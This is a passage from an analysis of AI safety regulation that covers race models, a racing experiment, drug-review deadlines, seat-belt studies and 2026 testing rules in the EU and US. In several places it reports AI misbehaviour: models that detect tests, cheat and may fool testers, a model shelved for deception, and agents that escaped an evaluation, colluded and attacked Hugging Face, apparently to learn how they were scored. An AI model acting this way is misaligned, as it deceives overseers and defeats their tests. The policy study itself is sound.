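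The assumption that the specialist can't reduce safety is also too optimistic. In the revised draft, Laufer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that adapting a model to improve its performance can weaken its safeguards, especially if its weights (the numbers that make up the model) are public. A minimum standard for the model maker alone would then guarantee less safety than the example suggests, which is a reason to regulate both firms.

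### What changes when there are rivals

The model has only one model maker and one specialist, who are partners, so it can't show how a minimum standard affects a race between developers. In a race, a low common standard can make even a developer who already exceeds it more careful.

In a race, a minimum standard for a rival makes a developer less likely to lose its lead by taking extra care. The partnership gives a different result because the specialist's care replaces the model maker's. A minimum standard for the specialist guarantees that someone will do the safety work, so the model maker has less reason to do it. The effect of a weak rule therefore depends on whether the firm it binds competes with the others or supplies the same safety.

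Competition between model makers might prevent some of the free-riding. With a floor of 0.4, the specialist's payoff is only 0.04 if its supplier does no safety work. If a second model maker offered a model with a safety level of 0.25 on the same terms, the specialist's payoff from switching would be back up to 0.188. The original supplier would then have to improve its model or lose the customer. This works only if the specialist can judge the safety of what it buys and has another supplier to choose from. Laufer and colleagues leave competition for later work, but suggest that model makers might specialise, with some serving the industries that care most about safety and others serving the rest.

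Frontier developers also build their own chatbots and coding agents, for which they pay all the costs and keep all the revenue. In the example, such a developer would choose a safety level of 1 without any law, so a floor below 1 would change nothing. The backfire therefore applies to products that other firms build on a developer's model. Externalities could still lead the developer to choose less safety than society would want.

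### Are weak rules worth having?

People often use "weak" more broadly, for any rule that requires little of developers. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Michael Dickens (2026) considers whether such rules reduce the risk of human extinction. Dickens wants an international ban on AI far more capable than people until someone can prove it safe, but supports weak rules in the meantime.

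Dickens thinks mandatory safety testing has only a small chance of catching a catastrophic problem in time. An AI capable of killing everyone could probably fool its testers, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Testing could do more if a bad result forced the developer to shut the model down, but Dickens thinks a law requiring this would be much stronger than any passed so far.

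The concern that safety tests can be fooled applies mainly to an AI that hides its abilities. It applies less to people misusing a model, because misuse doesn't require the model to deceive its testers. Dickens's estimate is therefore more convincing for loss of control than for catastrophic risk as a whole.

The indirect benefits may be larger. Published test results and legal protection for employees who report problems both keep warning signs visible. Testing also gives governments the information they would need to write a later law that stops dangerous models. Dickens prefers testing to incident reporting, which depends too much on luck.

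But a light rule could also make a stronger one less likely. Politicians may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and campaigners may spend time on the light rule that they could have spent on something better. Dickens thinks this diversion of effort is often small. For example, publicly supporting California's or New York's frontier AI bill did not divert effort from a stronger bill, because no stronger bill was competing with it.

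A weak law's effect on the chance of passing a strong one could easily outweigh its direct effect on risk. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, that a weak law would cut it to 9.8 percent, and that a strong law would cut it to 5 percent (all invented numbers). If the strong law has a 20 percent chance of passing either way, the overall risk is 9 percent without the weak law and 8.84 percent with it. But if the weak law lowers that chance below about 16.7 percent, the overall risk rises above 9 percent. If it raises the chance to 25 percent, the overall risk falls to 8.6 percent.

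Dickens looked for evidence on whether small rules lead to bigger ones and found it inconclusive. Some but not all weak laws were followed by strong ones, and where they were, a change in public attitudes may have caused both. The most rigorous relevant study Dickens found was a 1983 review of experiments on whether people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The results were mixed, and some suggested the opposite effect.

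Companies may also respond to a light rule by lowering their own standards. Most frontier developers already publish safety frameworks, and Dickens worries that a law requiring them to follow what they publish could lead them to promise less. Like the model maker in Laufer and colleagues' example, they would comply with the law while doing less than before. A legal minimum for the framework's contents would limit this but make the rule more demanding. Companies object that regulation might interfere with better rules of their own, which Dickens finds hard to believe given their records.

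Dickens concludes that weak rules are good and strong ones much better, but admits that the case for putting strong rules first is far from settled. That conclusion seems reasonable for rules on frontier developers. It is less safe to apply it to a low standard that covers only the firms that adapt their models, because Laufer and colleagues find that a weak standard for those firms can be worse than none.

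## How people and industries behave: race experiments, protein structures, drug reviews and cars

The models so far assume that developers respond to rules and rivals by weighing their payoffs. Nobody has observed the same AI race with and without a testing law, so the evidence on real behaviour comes from experiments in which volunteers play technology companies, and from other fields where people trade speed against safety or quality.

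### A race for £2

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 point each that round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

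Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. The 10, 60 and 90 percent versions had 98, 105 and 138 participants, respectively.

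The table gives the points a player could expect over an average race of nine rounds, and then how often participants chose unsafe from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe | Always safe against always unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
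| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, the two players do slightly better if both are always unsafe, so their individual and shared interests don't conflict. At 60 and 90 percent, they do far better if both are always safe, but a player can still gain by occasionally choosing the unsafe option. Over nine rounds at a maximum of 60 percent, a player who makes one unsafe choice followed by eight safe ones beats an always-safe rival by half a step. This strategy wins the whole prize with only a 7 percent chance of a setback, and is worth about 103 points instead of 59.

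Participants chose the unsafe option about 8 percentage points less often when the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent than when it was 10 percent. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no difference. One chart caption in the paper reverses the effect of higher risk, but the rates and the discussion in the text both show that it reduced unsafe choices.

The experiment was designed to make that last comparison. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions: that people would act more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would influence how often they chose the unsafe option. The results supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent version after seeing how the first participants behaved.

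The finding in the paper's title comes from a further search through the data. The strongest pattern was imitation. If a player's rival had just chosen unsafe, the player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. After a round in which both players had been safe, each extra step behind in the race also raised the odds of an unsafe choice, by about a third. This second result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices.

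The pattern also reversed for players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival. They were somewhat more likely to choose unsafe again the further ahead they were. One likely reason is that unsafe choices put players ahead, so players who favor them tend to be leading. The claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore stronger than the data support. There is much stronger evidence that players copy a rival's unsafe choices, though Fernández Domingos and Han warn that even this association may not be causal.

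If developers behave this way, a common rule that makes one of them more careful should make the others more careful too, as the race models predict. The results are less encouraging about liability. The maximum risk represents the developer's own loss in a catastrophe, and when it was raised from 10 to 60 percent, people still chose the unsafe option more than half the time.

The experiment can't show what a mandate would do, because it had no required test, minimum number of safe rounds or regulator. It also can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from competition, because every player had a rival. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the game had no externality, whereas a real catastrophe would also harm those who came second. Because the loser faced no risk of a setback, it made sense to finish second on purpose when the maximum risk was 90 percent. Against a rival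 who is always unsafe, a player who is safe once and unsafe afterwards finishes half a step behind with 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for being unsafe throughout.

The experimenters could fairly easily add a mandate to this game. For example, they could require both players to choose safe for the first three rounds and see whether the players made up for it by being less safe afterwards.

### When regulation lowers welfare

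The game simplifies an earlier model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which a population of developers race in pairs and copy whichever strategy earns more. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability p of a setback in which it loses everything it has earned. The results depend on whether the race is short or long.

In a short race, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two safe developers get half the prize each on average. Two unsafe developers finish s times sooner, so they earn s times as much per unit of time, but each keeps its earnings only with probability 1 − p. They are therefore better off both being safe when

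s(1 − p) < 1, so p > 1 − 1/s

This doesn't mean that they will be safe. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Suppose half the population is safe and half is unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one, each multiplied by s(1 − p). Adding these up, safety spreads through the population only when

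3s(1 − p) < 1, so p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe developers are 50 percent faster, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, which gives three regions.

| Chance of a setback | Better for developers as a group | What they end up doing | Effect of enforcing safety on their average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Lowers it |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Raises it |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | None |

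Han and colleagues call these the innovation, dilemma and compliance zones, and argue that regulation is needed only in the dilemma zone. That zone gets bigger with more developers, because an unsafe developer is then more likely to win. With five developers, it runs from 33 to 94 percent.

In a long race, the final prize is so far off that income along the way matters more. In Han and colleagues' main example, safety costs each developer half its income when everyone is safe. If nobody monitors the developers, they earn more as a group by being unsafe until the chance of a setback reaches 50 percent. But once the chance is above 25 percent, developers who start safe and then copy their rival do better than unsafe ones. Between 25 and 50 percent, developers are therefore too careful to maximize their profits, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking.

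That conclusion depends on what they mean by welfare, which is the average payoff of the developers. They also consider setbacks that hurt the other developers in the race, but leave out harm to everyone else. Suppose each setback in the short race also costs outsiders nine times what it costs the developer. The lower threshold then falls from 33 percent to

(1 − 1/s)/(1 + 9) = 3.3 percent

and most of the innovation zone becomes part of the dilemma zone. Even where enforcing safety does lower welfare, it isn't a backfire, because safe developers never have setbacks in this model and enforcing safety therefore always reduces the danger. What developers lose is speed and money.

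The experiment's three risk levels fall into the three zones of the short race. The model predicts that unsafe choices will be common at 10 and 60 percent risk and rare at 90, but they were about as common at 90 as at 60. This isn't an exact test, since unsafe players in the experiment couldn't finish the race sooner, but it is a reason not to rely on the model's sharp boundaries.

### Racing to publish protein structures

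Scientists who work out the shape of a protein also race, because the first to publish gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025) studied these races in *Race to the Bottom* to see whether competition lowers the quality of work.

In Hill and Stein's model, a scientist who spends longer on a project improves it but is more likely to be beaten to publication. A simple version shows how this works. Let quality after t years be 1 − e⁻ᵗ, let rivals publish first at a rate of λ a year, and suppose a beaten project is worth nothing. The scientist's expected payoff is

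V · e^(−λt) · (1 − e⁻ᵗ)

where V is the importance of the project. The best time to publish is ln(1 + 1/λ), when quality is 1/(1 + λ). At a λ of 0.1, the scientist waits 2.4 years and reaches a quality of 0.91. At 0.5, the scientist publishes after 1.1 years with a quality of 0.67. V multiplies the payoff at every date, so importance alone doesn't make anyone hurry. But important projects attract more rivals, which raises λ. The most important work should therefore be the most rushed and the worst done.

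Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, an archive of the structures of proteins and other large molecules. It suits the purpose because it scores every structure by objective standards, including how well the structure fits the experimental data and how fine the detail is. Scientists also report when they took their samples to a synchrotron, a machine that produces powerful X-rays. These dates show how many scientists were working on the same protein, as Matt Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*.

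As predicted, structures that looked more promising in advance attracted more competition, took less time and were of lower quality. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

Important proteins may be harder to work on, which could explain why the work on them was worse. Hill and Stein therefore looked separately at scientists whose jobs give them less reason to care about publishing first. Among these scientists, the gap in quality between promising proteins and others was smaller. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the gap would have been just as large, so the race seems to have caused at least part of it.

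This is the most direct field evidence here that racing lowers care. Like AI developers, the scientists had to choose between working longer and finishing first, and they were experts. It also suggests that objective scores aren't enough to stop a race from lowering quality if the first to finish still gets most of the reward. The main difference is the stakes. A poor structure can mislead other scientists, but someone can redo it, and it doesn't endanger the person who produced it. An AI developer has some reason to fear its own mistakes, which might make it more careful than the scientists, though in the experiment a larger private risk had only a modest effect.

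### Drug reviews that run up against a deadline

A required test may also get worse if the testers are rushed. In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, collect fees from drug companies. In return, the agency had to decide on nine out of ten applications within six months for the most urgent drugs and within 12 months for the others. The 12-month deadline was cut to ten months in 1997. If the agency missed its targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

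Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the approval dates of 1,034 drugs from 1950 to 2008. After the law, approvals bunched up just before the deadline. An urgent drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Approvals showed no such peak before the law.

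Whether the rushed approvals were worse is more controversial. An earlier study by Carpenter and two other colleagues found that drugs approved close to a deadline were more likely to prove dangerous later. The FDA pointed out errors in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported the new results. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 percent later received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind, or left the market, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs.

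The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, and the drug's novelty and urgency. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black box warning were 3.3 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. These estimates are very imprecise, as the published standard errors imply ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

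Carpenter and colleagues suspect the harm comes from the last stage of a review, when officials consult outside experts and settle the wording of the label. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained that they had to rush the labels. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They argue that the 2012 study contains clear errors and leaves out other obvious explanations. With cleaned data and those explanations included, they find that the link is neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, so the critics aren't disinterested, but their objection is plausible because the corrected figures include only about 13 dangerous drugs in one group and 11 in the other. Carpenter admitted that the original study had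 missed four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had missed many too.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals surge in December. About 20 percent come in that month, compared with about 8 percent if they were spread evenly. Drugs approved in these surges had more harmful effects later, especially those approved fastest. Cohen and colleagues think that officials hurry to finish pending applications before the holidays and review them less strictly. This supports the general idea that hurried reviews are worse, and it doesn't rely on Carpenter's disputed comparison because it uses the time of year rather than the legal deadline.

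None of this shows that the 1992 law made drugs more dangerous overall. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after the law in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* and found no significant difference in the rate of black box warnings. Both findings could be right, because the fees paid for more reviewers, which may have improved the average review enough to make up for the rushed ones.

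The lesson for AI concerns testers more than developers. An outside tester with 30 days to examine a model before others get access is like an FDA reviewer in the last month before a fixed deadline, with companies waiting. The tester may well be worse off, because a drug reviewer starts with clinical trial results and works to well-established standards. A testing law that sets a deadline should also pay for enough testers and let them extend the deadline when they find something worrying. Otherwise a developer could pass on time without anyone having examined the model properly.

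### Safer cars and faster driving

The best-known evidence for risk compensation comes from cars. Sam Peltzman's 1975 study examined the safety devices, such as seat belts, that American law began requiring in new cars in the 1960s. Engineering estimates implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them. Peltzman used data from before the rules to project how many people would have died without them, and concluded that the rules hadn't reduced deaths. In the year-by-year figures, fewer people seemed to be dying inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if drivers felt safer and took more risks.

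Drivers would have to change their behaviour a lot to offset the devices' benefit completely. If deaths would be 20 percent higher without the devices, the devices prevent one death in six when driving stays the same. To cancel this, drivers would have to get into dangerous situations 20 percent more often.

Later work has mostly found smaller effects. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared American states that introduced these laws at different times. Greater use of seat belts reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. More reckless driving would also endanger people outside the car, whom seat belts don't protect, but Cohen and Einav found no significant increase in deaths among them.

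Racing drivers seem to respond more to safety measures than ordinary drivers do. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the American stock car series, because records of individual races make driving behaviour easier to measure than on public roads. As the cars became safer, drivers drove more recklessly and had more accidents, but not enough to cancel the benefit. Adam Pope and Robert Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, also found more accidents after NASCAR required every driver to wear a head and neck restraint.

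A racing driver gains more than a commuter by going slightly faster, which may be why risk compensation is easier to see on the track. AI developers are closer to the racing driver in this respect. But even on the track the offset was only partial, and Peltzman, whose result was the most pessimistic of these, found that safety rules achieved nothing. For a safety rule to increase total risk, as Trammell's model allows, the offset would have to exceed 100 percent.

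AI differs from cars in two ways that make it look more worrying. The car and the road limit how much extra risk a driver can take in a safer car, but a developer with better safeguards can build a much more capable system or release it to far more people. A driver who takes more risks is also likely to be among the injured, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who had no say in the decision, like the pedestrians in Peltzman's figures.

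## Testing frontier models in 2026: what is required and what competition does to it

By December 2026, the European Union required developers to test frontier models and could fine those that did not. In the United States, federal testing was voluntary, and state laws mostly required developers to publish what they do.

### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm that comes from a model's most advanced abilities. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that level (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

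These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, access a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, as Gao (2026) reported in Yicai's *EU AI regulation enters "substantive enforcement" stage*.

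For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest possible fine is €1.5 billion. Its deterrent effect also depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose, using invented figures, that skipping the tests brought a release forward by enough to earn €400 million, and that the AI Office caught one such case in four. The expected fine would be €375 million, so skipping the tests would still be slightly profitable. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

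A developer can show that it complies by following the EU's code of practice, or else it must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Besides the testing duty and the effort minimum, the code requires signatories to send regulators a safety report before release, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, from an independent website about the act. They must also have qualified outsiders assess the model. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, for a model already shown to be comparably safe and for a developer that makes reasonable efforts but can't find an evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot if there aren't enough evaluators.

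The code also contains a sort of risk limit. Under its fourth commitment, a developer specifies which systemic risks it considers acceptable and decides on that basis whether to go ahead. Unless the AI Office objected, a developer could set the limit at the level of risk it would have taken anyway and change nothing.

### What American law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. A violation can carry a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and takes effect in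 January 2027.

Both state laws are disclosure laws, so they fall outside the four kinds of requirement, although California makes a developer's own promises enforceable. That could encourage rivals to take more care too, or lead developers to promise less. Federal law could override parts of the state laws. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft, released in June, that would temporarily block certain state AI laws.

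The federal government relies on agreements with developers. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios reported at the time that the agreements allow the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed, to evaluate models before and after public release. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

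The framework that followed the June executive order is narrower, covering only models whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. According to the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models pass it. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days, so a developer could take part and offer only two days.

The White House announced that the framework was final without disclosing the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It still hadn't published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with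 nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as assessors, since they don't depend on developers' money. Using them would take some extra time, but the centres it names already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

| Rule | Kind of requirement | What triggers it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 55 | Testing duty, plus a duty to reduce risks | 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision | Yes, with fines since August 2026 |
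| EU code of practice | Effort minimum, outside testing and a self-chosen risk limit | Signing the code | Voluntary, but others must show adequate methods of their own |
| California | Disclosure | 10²⁶ training operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | Yes |
| New York | Disclosure | Similar to California's | From January 2027 |
| US testing agreements | Testing by agreement | Signing an agreement | No |
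| US framework | Access period with no minimum | Classified threshold for hacking ability | No |

The companies that signed the White House accord have also promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The scope of these tests matters because testing for some dangers can displace work on others. The American framework tests hacking ability, so a developer short of staff might neglect biological weapons or loss of control to prepare for that test. The European duty covers all three, along with harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). On paper, that leaves fewer dangers untested, though how much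 of each danger the tests cover is a separate question.

### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, as American companies raced to release models, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some outside testers said developers were giving them far less time with new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers also often had to share a single connection with a usage cap, so they couldn't run large tests in the time they had.

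Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and an outside test team has a 10 percent chance of finding it on any given day (an invented figure). The team has a 79 percent chance of finding the flaw in 15 working days, but only a 27 percent chance in three. If a developer cuts testing to three days and the team misses the flaw, the developer can still truthfully report that outsiders tested the model and found nothing.

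Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluator METR, told Axios that the short deadlines and limited access both arise because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". A tester that asks for another month, or publishes an embarrassing result, may not get the next model. A legal right of access would help even if it required no more testing than companies already allow. The EU code moves toward such a right by requiring signatories to give outside evaluators adequate access.

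This evidence is anecdotal. The testers were unnamed, there are no figures for test lengths in earlier years, and competition wasn't the only pressure on the testers. Many of the older tests had become too easy for the models, and the new ones cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder hacking test that would need unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Testing would therefore have become harder even with a single developer, though a developer without rivals could have waited for the results.

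Since then, the two companies with the longest-standing federal agreements have given some testers more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access much like employees' and that the company couldn't veto their reports. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside groups. Both companies can still withhold some information from publication and could end the arrangements.

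### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies make allowances for competition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

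There is a reasonable argument for such a clause when the danger is misuse. If a criminal can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, a developer that guards its own model prevents few crimes and mostly inconveniences honest customers. The argument fails for loss of control, because each system adds its own risk. Suppose a rival's system has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the developer's has a 1 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 6 percent. If the developer relaxed its safeguards and its own risk rose to 4 percent, it would still be more protective than the rival, but the total would rise to 8.8 percent. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule this out if the company can estimate the increase and is willing to act on the estimate while losing customers.

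Anthropic's earlier safety policy contained a similar exception. Version 3, adopted in 2026, instead distinguishes between safeguards the company plans to use regardless of what other developers do and safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Some of the strongest precautions therefore depend on other developers taking them too.

These policies fit the race models well, since developers openly state in them that their best level of care depends on their rivals' care. If a common rule required a given safeguard, no rival could trigger the clause by going without it. Still, a written permission to relax safeguards isn't evidence that any developer has relaxed them, and a company might include one mainly to persuade governments to regulate its competitors.

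### A release that OpenAI called off

Competition hasn't always stopped developers from acting on bad test results. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after testing its alignment, or how reliably it does what its operators intend. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. No law required OpenAI to run the tests or specified how it had to respond to the results.

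OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases more generally. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the developer with the highest score always wins the race, so a developer with close rivals would risk losing by slowing down. The slowdown is easier to explain with models in which luck matters, or in which developers stand to lose a lot from their own accidents, since OpenAI had just had a serious accident.

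OpenAI may have lost fairly little by waiting. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so OpenAI went only weeks without a new flagship model. A developer might accept a month's delay to fix a model that disobeys instructions, a fault customers dislike anyway, but not a year's delay to address a danger customers never see.

Developers also take this care under the threat of regulation. Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* that the leading companies were cooperating with the White House in the spring partly "to avoid more draconian steps". If the threat of a mandate already makes developers more careful, passing one may change their behaviour less than expected, and ruling one out for good might make them less careful.

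### What the tests miss

OpenAI's tests caught a problem, but nobody knows how many problems such tests miss. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

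Passing a safety test is weak evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would probably pass too. In an invented example, there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and a safe model passes the test 95 percent of the time. If a dangerous model passes only 10 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 to 2.6 percent. If a dangerous model passes 60 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 13.6 percent. A mandate that requires the weaker test will produce many passes but do little to improve safety, and a developer that trusts those passes may drop precautions it would otherwise have kept.

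Tests can also become less reliable as models improve. Models already detect when they are being tested, and Chan told Axios that they also cheat more than they used to, so testers have to guess how they would behave outside the test. Nearly every frontier model now does well on older tests, so the scores no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a slightly less dangerous one. Amin Karbasi of Cisco suspects that when every model scores 95 percent, companies may be training on the test.

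Article 55 deals with part of this by requiring methods that reflect the state of the art instead of naming particular tests. But if METR is right, the state of the art can't yet rule out misalignment at one of the companies that have worked on it most. METR could see that only because it had material the public didn't. If it had relied on the published report, it would have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring than it did, which is a good argument for giving outside reviewers confidential access.

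### Accidents during a test

Testing can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR's investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

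A test for dangerous abilities has to give the model a chance to use them. Testers may ask a model to attack a simulated network, or they may study a version with most of its safeguards removed. The Future of Life Institute notes that evaluators under the EU code can get such versions. Removing safeguards makes the test more informative, but it also makes an escape more serious.

A mandate could in principle add more risk this way than it removes. Suppose an untested release has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and testing halves that to 1 percent, but each evaluation has a 0.3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe itself. With one evaluation, the total is 1.3 percent, so testing is worthwhile. If four bodies each run their own version of the same test, and the last three find nothing new, the total rises to 2.2 percent, which is higher than the risk without testing. These numbers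 are invented, and 0.3 percent is probably far too high for current models, since the break-in was nowhere near a catastrophe. But the example shows why governments should share results where they can, and why a law that requires dangerous tests should also require secure places to run them.

OpenAI was running the evaluation without a mandate and would presumably test hacking ability in any case, so the break-in isn't evidence against mandates as such. It may even strengthen the case for oversight. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Chan thinks tighter isolation, monitoring and earlier testing all help, though none solves the basic difficulty of containing something much smarter than the people who built the container.

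### Models that never reach the public

Earlier testing matters because a developer can use a model heavily before releasing it, or without ever doing so. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a smart misaligned model will already cause harm during training or internal tests. In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

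Requiring a test only before release makes internal use relatively more attractive. Suppose a developer would gain 10 from releasing a model and 7 from using it only for its own research. If the expense and delay of testing reduce the gain from release by 2, release is still worth 8, so the developer tests the model and releases it. If they reduce it by 4, release is worth only 6, so the developer keeps the model in-house, where the law doesn't require a test. Total risk might still fall, since criminals can't misuse a model they can't reach. But the developer could still lose control of the model, and that danger may grow if it uses the model to build a successor. Rivals also can't see what the system can do, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model makes mutual restraint harder to maintain.

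European law partly covers models that developers use internally. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. However, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can also count as on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. So the law may well cover a model that runs part of a company's daily operations, but not the same model when researchers use it to design experiments, which is the use that worries people most.

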